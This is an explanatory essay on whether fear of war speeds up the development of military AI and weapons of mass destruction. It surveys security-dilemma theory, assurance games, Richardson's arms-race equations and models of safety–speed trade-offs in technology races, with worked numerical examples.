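# How fear of war could speed up military AI and weapons of mass destruction

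## What the claim says and what would show it

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk hold that the expectation of war, even if no war comes, leads governments to develop dangerous new weapons sooner and less carefully than they would if relations were calmer. Stephen Clare, who had worked on conflict between great powers at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises charitable donors, argued in 2022 that decision-makers who think war is more likely spend more on military technology and accept riskier projects because they want an advantage over their rivals. He had in mind military AI, new weapons of mass destruction, and weapons that nobody could yet foresee. Once such weapons exist, states might use them by accident, as nearly happened with nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War.

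The argument is about attitudes to risk as much as money. Clare drew on Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who reasoned that a military which suspects an opponent of pursuing a weapon feels bound to pursue it too, if only to learn how to defend against it. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Danzig also explained why the resulting lead does not necessarily make anyone safer. Superiority may deter attacks, but it does not prevent the accidents that complex, opaque new systems will produce. Rivals then copy the technology, often with weaker safety standards.

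Others made the claim before and after Clare. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, said that countries become more willing to take risks to develop a technology first, and gave the example of India's nuclear weapons programme, which followed its 1962 war with China. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* states the historical part of the claim most strongly, saying that competition between great powers has accelerated such technologies and even caused some of them. The report expresses much less confidence about how this affects the overall risk of catastrophe, and leaves open whether some of the effects raise or lower it.

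Clare had two reservations of his own. First, frightened states also build defences, and good defences limit the harm from accidents as well as attacks, so a more tense world could conceivably be safer. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, gives examples of possible defences, such as better cybersecurity for command networks and satellites that give leaders more time to understand a crisis. The contributors were still pessimistic about the short to medium term. Second, Clare was unsure how large the effect would be. He left it out of his numerical model of the routes from great power conflict to catastrophe because he was too uncertain about how it worked. The probabilities he did publish compare a century that has a great power war with a century that has none, not a tense century with a calm one.

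### Tension, acceleration and the weapons in question

In *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999), the game theorist Barry O'Neill treated crisis tension as something mathematical models could clarify. He defined international tension as a "shared worry about an imminent conflict" and added that the worry may itself help to start the war. Clare used this definition, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it in *Great power conflict*.

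Tension in this sense can run high for decades without a war between the rivals, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. A state at war, by contrast, has public money, daily feedback from the battlefield and losses to avenge, and any of these can speed up its engineers even if fear of a future war would not. Tse's version of the claim starts from the observation that wars bring faster technological development. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of what happens when rivals fear a war and are not fighting one.

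Acceleration means that development or deployment came earlier, or on a larger scale, than it would have with less tension. Development means making a weapon, and deployment means putting it into service, whether or not it is ever used in combat. An arms race is a narrower idea than acceleration. It is an unusually rapid build-up in which each rival responds to the other. In 2022, Clare did not think military AI amounted to an arms race, since it took up a small part of military budgets. Fear could still have brought forward a programme too small to count as an arms race.

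Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, and it has three main uses. Decision support systems sift intelligence and recommend targets to commanders. Autonomous weapons, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces may also build AI into nuclear warning and command, where 80,000 Hours expects pressure to process data and make decisions faster. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a decision support system is not a weapon, because people decide whether to pass its targets on to the operators of weapons, autonomous or not. They also treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any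 human. Autonomous weapons therefore have no single date of arrival, so anyone who thinks fear sped up their development has to specify which capability came early.

The Archbishop of Canterbury used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" in his Christmas address of 1937, before the atomic bomb existed, according to Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. The diplomatic sense dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission on conventional armaments drew up a list, reproduced in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) from the UN disarmament office (UNODA): atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The UN General Assembly used almost the same wording in 1977. Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024)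 objects that the list comes with no explanation of what separates these weapons from conventional ones. In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, Carus (2012) counted more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, though most were variants of five. In everyday diplomatic use, the term covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as it does on UNODA's page *Weapons of mass destruction*.

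Military AI usually falls outside the definition of weapons of mass destruction. Much of it is software for analysis that kills nobody directly, and the autonomous weapons now in service do about as much damage as ordinary munitions. In the Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, proposed classifying armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. In a talk of the same name, he argued that such swarms could pass any casualty threshold and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The 1948 definition would include them if their effects matched those of the weapons it lists, so the disagreement is partly about what swarms will be able to do. Diplomats have so far handled the two subjects separately. A treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, while talks on autonomous weapons take place under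 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where negotiators took a decade to agree on even a rough characterisation of these weapons.

### How fear could bring weapons forward

Clare's sentence compresses several steps, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. Spelled out, the chain runs as follows.

1. Fear raises budgets and priority. During the Cold War the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, by the count in 80,000 Hours.

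2. Fear lowers the standard of testing. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) warned that the mere perception of an AI race would push every country to rush unsafe systems into use. This is a prediction, and a case in which officials knowingly cut a test short because of a rival would count for much more.

3. Fear weakens agreements that would have slowed the weapons down. Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine had raised tension with the West.

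4. Systems enter service earlier. Ukraine has put air and sea drones to use at a speed that *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes as unprecedented, although Ukraine is fighting a war and not merely fearing one.

5. Rivals see the new systems and fear more. China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and India in 2019, and both launches drew attention to the danger to the satellites on which the great powers' conventional and nuclear forces rely.

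The last step leads back to the first, and this can happen even if both sides arm only for defence. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A single programme can also involve several steps at once. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept investing in biological weapons for decades to seek a military advantage. Agents escaped from its research facilities and killed dozens of people.

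Fear can also encourage restraint at nearly every step. Brookings describes debates about arms control as rooted in fear, and frightened people made some of the boldest proposals for restraint. After the first atomic bombs, governments seriously discussed a plan for the United States to hand its bombs to the United Nations, which would then control fissile material production everywhere. The Cuban Missile Crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow. But restraint by one state does not always slow the technology overall. When Russian nuclear threats made the United States more cautious about what it sent to Ukraine, the Ukrainians put more effort into their own cruise missiles and heavy drones.

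### The missing comparison

Claiming that tension accelerated a weapon means comparing what happened with what would have happened in a less tense world, which nobody can observe. The warhead figures show that the great build-up took place during a period of high tension, but not how many warheads the two superpowers would have built if relations had been friendlier. It might have been perhaps a few hundred, or perhaps twenty thousand. 80,000 Hours imagines a "tension metre" that measures relations between great powers, and asks how much more worried readers would be about the coming decades if they learned that tension would be high. Its answer is "quite a lot", but it acknowledges in a note to the same article that it is hard to say how much safer technological development would be if the great powers cooperated.

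Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the fear by comparing two states with similar technical means but different enemies, or by following one state through a sudden change in the threat while its laboratories stay much the same. They can also check when a programme began. If it was under way before the fear arose, the fear cannot have started it, though it may have sped it up. Most importantly, a good comparison has to account for other causes that could have produced the same weapons at the same time.

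One of them is technical opportunity. States build what has become possible, and sometimes what enthusiasts only claim is possible. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions weapons that militaries test and field in response to hype. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a series of American "offset" strategies, each a plan to keep military superiority through a technical lead. The latest relies on AI, autonomy and hypersonic missiles. These plans were also aimed at rivals, so opportunity and fear are hard to separate here. Clare's historical example has the same weakness. He noted that missile submarines and intercontinental missiles arrived after 1945 amid mutual fear, but rockets and electronics also became good enough to build them in those years.

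Commercial progress is probably the strongest rival explanation for advances in military AI. States drove the development of nuclear and biological weapons, but private firms, as Tse observed in 2018, were always going to play a large part in AI. If companies improve their models every few months to sell them, armed forces will get better AI in calm times as well as tense ones. But Horowitz and Kahn point out that a system running on a battlefield weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions, and that it is not yet clear what large language models, the general-purpose systems behind commercial chatbots, would add to such a weapon. Commercial progress may therefore explain a good deal of the progress in decision support and less of it in autonomous weapons.

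Weapons programmes can also serve the interests of the people who build them. Founders Pledge notes that actors within states have incentives to encourage competition between states, and that this competition breeds secretive bureaucracies. An agency seeking funds may engage in threat inflation, which means overstating an enemy's strength or intentions, whether by honest error or to win support. Fear does move money in such a case, but the impulse came from inside the state. A useful test is whether support falls after better intelligence lowers the estimate of the threat, since a programme sustained by fear should then lose some of its backing. Prestige is another motive. O'Neill counted it among the ideas that matter in international negotiation, and a government that wants the standing of a nuclear power might pursue the bomb even without a dangerous neighbour.

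The most awkward possibility is that the weapons cause the tension. Project Ploughshares' *US China Considerations Report* (2025) treats great power competition as both a cause and a consequence of new military technology. 80,000 Hours describes the same loop for AI, in which countries race because leading appears to be an advantage, and the race worsens relations. Several academics who saw Clare's numerical model disliked it partly because it left out this loop. If arming raises tension, the two will be correlated even where tension has no effect on arming, so a researcher who attributes the whole correlation to fear will overstate fear's effect.

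None of these explanations excludes fear altogether, so the useful question is how much of the speed remains once they have taken their share.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Formal models show what states would do if they had certain aims and information, and they can identify conditions under which a race starts or stops. *The IAEA Solution*, for example, analyses a contest in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Historians have to establish whether any actual government reasons this way. With open archives, they can find out what leaders believed about an enemy when they approved a programme, and whether they changed course when the belief turned out to be false. But they have few cases, and in most of the famous ones somebody did build the weapon. Statistical studies can include states that felt threatened and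 did not arm, but threats do not fall on countries at random, and the weapons may have come before the threat. Experiments remove that problem because the researcher assigns the threat, but the participants risk nothing and command no laboratories. Observers of present programmes can record changes in budgets, testing rules and dates of entry into service, but secrecy limits what they see and they do not yet know the outcome. Only expert estimates directly address how much later a weapon would have come in a calmer world, since researchers can ask specialists that question, but the answers are judgements no better than the evidence behind them.

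## Models of why fear of attack makes states arm

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a widely used account of where the security dilemma comes from. No authority above states can enforce their promises, and leaders who are content with their borders today cannot bind their successors. Each state therefore provides for its own safety, often in ways that make others less safe. Britain once needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid or blockade any other country with a coast.

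Leaders often overlook how their own military measures affect other states. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation which thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. Jervis thought leaders who reason this way tend to arm too much because they believe arming costs only money.

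### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, a state can restore its safety with a smaller increase in spending than the one that alarmed it. The rival then needs a smaller increase still, and the build-up dies out. But if striking first gives a large advantage, states have to keep forces ready and react to ambiguous signs of attack, since the war may be over before their factories can produce more weapons.

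The other condition is whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If they can, a state can build forts without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys heavy mobile guns reveals that it plans to attack. The two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may gain by striking first. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find levels of arms that leave both secure. |
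| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Preparations for it give warning. | The safest world. |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter more than the truth. Before 1914, European governments had seen Bismarck win quick, easy wars and concluded that attack had the advantage, so they reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage instead. Leaders have even less experience to go on when a weapon is new.

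Drones are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis called a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter enemy territory, which makes range a rough guide. A short-range drone that destroys vehicles as they cross a front line mostly helps the side defending it, while a drone that can reach distant airfields is more useful to an attacker. But Egypt's air defences, which also had a limited range, protected its army as it attacked Israel in 1973, and small drones could protect an advancing army in the same way. Early conclusions about new weapons can also be wrong. After the 1973 war, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but further study cast doubt on this.

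Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars involving smaller powers are likely to speed up competition in military AI, because these wars demonstrate what works on the battlefield and spread it. They leave open whether this makes war between great powers more likely, which they think depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

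Rivals have almost no way to tell whether AI decision support is meant for offense or defense. Software that sorts satellite images can warn a commander of an attack or choose the targets for one, and outsiders can't see the code or the orders. Jervis classed warning systems as defensive, but he classed the means of hunting missile submarines as offensive because those submarines guarantee retaliation. A single AI system could help with both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Some of the analysts they cite worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. If he is right, decision support would be less dangerous,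 but rivals would find it just as hard to tell what it is for.

Defensive work is probably hardest to tell from offensive work in biological research. Scientists developing a vaccine may need to work with the pathogen and learn how an enemy could alter it, and a rival cannot be sure that the research will stop at defence. Danzig makes this point about pursuing a weapon in order to defend against it, and Jervis made a similar one about research into hunting submarines. Rendall and colleagues also cite warnings that AI could favour attackers by helping them to invent new biological weapons. However, germs cannot hold territory, so any advantage lies in killing people rather than in conquest, and an outbreak may spread back to the attacker. Even a good defence could alarm a rival, since a country that had vaccinated its people against an agent could use that agent more safely.

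### A game of trust

A game between two states makes the argument more exact. Each state either builds a weapon or holds back. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while its rival arms. Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither is an aggressor. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

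Let p be the probability that one state gives to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is above 2/3. A state that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back will therefore arm, although it would prefer that neither did. If the rival foresees this, it will arm as well.

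Fear of war can lead a government to arm in two ways. It can reduce trust, so that a government which was 75 per cent sure of its rival becomes only 60 per cent sure. It can also make facing an armed rival without the weapon seem worse. If the payoff for that outcome falls from 0 to −4, holding back is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4. This exceeds the value of arming, 2 + p, only if p is above 6/7, about 86 per cent. The government that was 75 per cent sure, and would have held back before, now arms even though its opinion of the rival has not changed.

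As Jervis describes them, Britain and Austria were in roughly these two positions after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely wait until a troublemaker had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its smaller neighbours' politics. American officials later disagreed about the same payoff when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates were almost certain that one would be catastrophic.

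With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if the odds that the rival will also hold back are greater than the gap between the payoff when both arm and the payoff for holding back while the rival arms. The gap is 2 at first and then widens to 6, which gives the two thresholds of 2 to 1 and 6 to 1. If the expectation of war makes both of those outcomes worse by the same amount, neither the gap nor the threshold changes. Fear of being unprepared leads to arming only if leaders think the weapon would help them in the war they fear. If they expect a nuclear war to destroy armed and unarmed countries alike, the gap shrinks and restraint becomes easier.

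If the payoff for arming alone also rises from 3 to 5, a state does better to arm whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which more trust would not help. Some of the disagreement about slowing down AI is about which game states are playing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two powers that can each race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. Under some conditions, which they call Trust, both powers prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses. Under others, which they call Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome, and this is most likely when the two are nearly level. The result depends heavily on how bad each government thinks it would be to lose control of such a system. Roussel and colleagues argue that this worry is growing,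 citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, but these are only indirect evidence of what leaders would do.

### Richardson's equations

The assurance game has a single move. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wanted to describe how a build-up develops over years. He used a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

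dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms and t is time, so dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure fatigue, the tendency of existing arms to slow further growth because they are expensive to maintain. The constants g and h represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons. The constant is negative for a country that is content.

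*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the levels at which the two countries' arms are in balance as (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) for the first country and (ah + lg)/(ab − kl) for the second. The balance is stable only if ab > kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction.

Two identical countries with a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l = 0.5 each settle at 20 units of arms. If fear makes them react more strongly, so that k = l = 0.8, they each settle at 50. The reaction is 60 per cent stronger but the arsenals are two and a half times as large, because each country responds to the other's response. At k = l = 1.1, kl is greater than ab, so the arsenals grow without limit, eventually by about 10 per cent in each unit of time.

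Grievances have a weaker effect. Halving g and h halves the two stable levels, to 10 and 25, but does not stop the growth in the unstable case. Even two contented countries can end up in an arms race. If k = l = 1.1 and g = h = −10, arms dwindle when both countries start below 100 units but grow when both start above it. Richardson thought that people often mistook defensiveness (k and l) for aggressive intentions (g and h).

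Tension enters the equations most naturally through k and l, since it has no symbol of its own. A frightened public may also accept more military spending, which would lower a and b. The runaway result also depends on what countries react to. Richardson tried a version where each country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. With the numbers above, two identical countries then settle at 10 units however strongly they react. He thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur, but he had no doubt that such rivalry has some effect.

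### Expected shifts in power

In these models fear leads states to arm, but weapons can also cause fear if one side expects them to change who would win a war. Suppose that two states, A and B, must divide something worth 100, and that a war over it would leave each of them 10 worse off. Today A would win with a probability of 0.7, so fighting now is worth 60 to A. If a new weapon is about to give B a 0.6 chance of winning, B will soon expect 50 from a war and will then concede at most 50 to avoid one. B can promise more, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. A therefore does better to attack now, even though the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared. If a war would instead leave each side 40 worse off, as a nuclear war might, fighting now is worth only 30 to A, and B would later concede up to 80 to avoid a war, so a bargain becomes possible.

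Bismarck once described preventive war as suicide from fear of death. But he also said, in a remark Jervis quotes, that no government that considered war inevitable would be foolish enough to let its enemy choose when it starts.

Once a state begins a weapons programme, its rival may want to strike before it succeeds, so both sides have more reason to expect a war soon. This is one way that arming can add to the tension that prompted it. The danger may also speed up the programme, because a state that expects an attack on its laboratories has a reason to finish early.

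Rendall and colleagues considered whether AI could provoke a preventive war, and gave several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading countries in AI are the United States and China. Still, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. These arguments concern superintelligence, which is an extreme case. Software that made targeting somewhat more accurate would shift power much less, so the motive to attack would be weaker. But because AI is hard to measure, each side may misjudge how far power has shifted, and both may go to war believing they can win.

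### How well the models hold up

Richardson tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's growth against the total, the points lay almost on a straight line, as the equations predicted. But there were only four points, and the fit cannot show that the two alliances were reacting to each other. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that the same exponential growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from both sides reacting to a third party.

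Richardson's equations fit other rivalries less well. According to Smith, most surveys of this research find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type in data on military spending or capability. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 gave more support to a stable pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

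A poor fit does not prove that fear is unimportant. To test the equations, a researcher has to choose a measure of arms, a time lag and often an exchange rate, and any of these choices could cause the poor fit. A researcher can also keep changing them until the equations fit, so a good fit deserves some suspicion too. Richardson himself claimed only that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

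The political scientist Charles Glaser argued that people who do stop to think will sometimes decide to arm, and can be right to do so. If a rival really is aggressive, or if attack has a large advantage, restraint may invite war. Arms races could then accompany wars without causing them, because both result from the same dangerous situation. Glaser criticised only states that arm when their circumstances do not call for it. Jervis had also recognised the opposite mistake. Many in Britain remembered the First World War as avoidable, so the government treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure state with limited grievances that it could satisfy. A state with good reason to fear attack may be wise to build a weapon early, but its fear has still sped up the weapon's development.

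Governments often do not know whether a rival is peaceful or aggressive. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, studied how a peaceful state can prove its good faith, and concluded that it needs to make a sacrifice that an aggressor would be unwilling to make. One of his examples was Mikhail Gorbachev's large concessions to the West in the late 1980s. The sacrifice has to be large enough to convince the other side, but not so dangerous that a peaceful state would refuse to make it.

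Fear makes reassurance harder, as the assurance game shows. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. Suppose also that every peaceful rival would make a certain gesture and then hold back, and that every aggressor would arm, even if it had made the gesture. With the original payoffs, the gesture is convincing if fewer than half of aggressors would make it. If the payoff for holding back alone drops to −4, the gesture is convincing only if fewer than one in six would. Frightened states therefore need larger gestures from each other when each is less willing to risk making one.

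Agreements can also directly make it less dangerous for a state to limit its arms. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Japan could not defeat the American fleet far from Japanese waters, but the United States would have found it difficult to attack Japan.

The main weakness of these models for studying acceleration is that they describe quantities of arms. Richardson's equations can explain why a country has 50 weapons instead of 20, but the claim that fear speeds up weapons development is largely about when weapons that do not yet exist will arrive. Smith notes that x and y could stand for quality, such as missile accuracy, but a steady improvement in accuracy is different from an invention. The assurance game can represent the decision to begin a programme, but it does not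 represent time, and it assumes that any state that decides to arm gets the weapon.

Smith also describes Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator's 1999 argument that new military technologies could mean the end of Richardson's approach. Richardson's equations implicitly assume that extra effort brings constant or declining returns. If each extra unit of effort yields more than the last, the leader becomes even more dominant in its chosen technology, and weaker rivals have a reason to look for a different kind of weapon. The same two countries could also settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and arms control might move them between the two. Fear could then affect which weapons a state develops as well as how many it builds.

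## Models of races for weapons that may fail

Real weapons sometimes explode on the test stand, misread a radar signal or escape from the laboratory, but the assurance game leaves out such failures. A government in a hurry can skip some of the checks that would prevent them. The safety–speed trade-off is the degree to which making a system safer delays or weakens it. Several researchers have modelled how rivalry affects the choice between safety and speed.

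Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the simplest of these models in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were modelling teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but thought the model would also suit other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, so more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest score finishes first and uses the technology. That team succeeds with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success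 as bad as a disaster.

### How careful a leader can afford to be

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The laggard would then win, and its gamble would be worth just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

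s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues reached the same result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also worked out the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. With a lead of 0.2, the model gives these results:

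| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

The teams are equally skilled in every row, and the lead is the same. Only the cost of losing has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but e in this derivation is the laggard's enmity. The leader has to cut corners because the laggard wants so badly to avoid losing. A calm government that is ahead may therefore have to take risks if its rival is frightened, or if it only believes that its rival is frightened.

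The size of the lead depends partly on luck. If two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is about 42 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and 67 per cent at an enmity of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 83 per cent, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability.

### Fear of war as a rise in enmity

A government that expects to fight the winner has more to lose from coming second, so fear of war can be treated as a rise in enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity might be high because the states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would endanger the loser. They presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also think that even bitter rivals would accept little risk to build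 the next fighter jet first, since coming second would make little difference. Fear of war should therefore matter most for weapons that governments expect to decide the war.

However, whether fear of war makes governments careless in these models depends on how much it makes them dread losing compared with a disaster. Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and a disaster. Suppose a government values winning at 1, losing at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, which gives an enmity of 0.5. If fear of war reduces the value of losing to 0, enmity rises to 1 and the government takes less care. But a disaster is also more dangerous when war seems near, because the other side may mistake an accident for an attack. If the value of a disaster falls to −1, enmity returns to 0.5 and the government is as careful as before.

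Tension can probably also raise budgets, make governments more secretive and bring new states into the race. Both models, however, treat capabilities as fixed and start after the states have decided to compete. Both also assume that someone eventually builds the technology. In the table, the leader's score rises by 0.8 as its safety falls from 1 to 0.2, so it finishes earlier, but the model has no way to convert that rise into months. The models are therefore more useful for explaining why frightened states might build a weapon carelessly than for estimating how much sooner they would have it.

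### Close races and secret ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so two exactly equal teams would take no precautions, however slight their enmity. That is hard to believe of real governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the state that is behind sometimes win by luck. How much a lead counts depends on a parameter they call decisiveness, m. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 60 per cent of the time if m is 4 and about 73 per cent if m is 10.

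For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the safety level in this model is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 4, both take every precaution. If enmity doubles to 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. If decisiveness rises to 10 instead, the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. But at a decisiveness of 2 or less, equal states take full precautions at every level of enmity in the model, because they gain too little from skipping them. Fear of war should therefore have less effect on early research, when nobody knows which line of work will succeed, than on the last stages of a well-understood project. Officials who believe exaggerated claims about rapid, certain progress may act as if they were in those last stages.

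The risk of disaster also depends on what the rivals know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams were safest when they knew nobody's capability, including their own. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2, with an enmity of 1, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it then wins only if the other team is weak too. If both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks when their capabilities are close.

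Openness can also reduce the danger. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is usually safer unless decisiveness is high, because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Governments that expect war tend to hide their programmes, which, according to this finding, makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

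Their example of a close public race is the space race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, pushed the delayed American satellite programme forward. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded less than two months later. The case fits the model, but they offer only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, chosen as an illustration. Testing the model would require cases chosen without regard to their outcomes.

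Unlike these two models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a state wait. In the model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

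In this model, whether a close race is more dangerous than a wide gap depends on the level of enmity and the laggard's technology. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a wide gap is safer. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it does not yet understand. Catching up lowers the shared risk in that case, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A frightened state that is some way behind may therefore be more reckless than one that is level with its rival.

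Under some conditions, the laggard's decision depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that its crude version will end the race, whether by winning it or by causing a disaster. If the laggard uses the crude version when this product is above 0.3, for example, enmity must be above 0.5 when the chance is 60 per cent and above 0.75 when it is 40 per cent. When the chance is 25 per cent, no level of enmity in the model is enough, so fear cannot persuade the laggard to use a version this unlikely to end the race.

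Making a weapon safer can also make states more likely to use it. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues varied the chance that each use of the most powerful version would cause a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both states could settle on not using that version. Below about 17 per cent, they always used it, and the overall danger was greater. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall danger. This is less of a concern at high enmity, because the states may already be using the dangerous version, in which case any improvement reduces the danger.

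### When racing is against a state's own interest

In all these models, a disaster is at least as bad for a state as losing the race. If it is much worse, a state may do better not to race. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from losing control of superintelligence be several times larger than the benefit of winning safely. They assumed that a state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses.

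A simplified case with their numbers shows how much the choice to race depends on what the rival will do. Let C measure how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose a state will win if it races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its rival will win safely if the state pauses. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If losing is worth nothing, racing is better as long as C is below about 5.7. If losing is worth 0.3, because the loser shares some of the benefits, that threshold falls to about 3.7. But if the rival will race and win whenever this state pauses, the 15 per cent risk exists either way, so racing is better however large C is.

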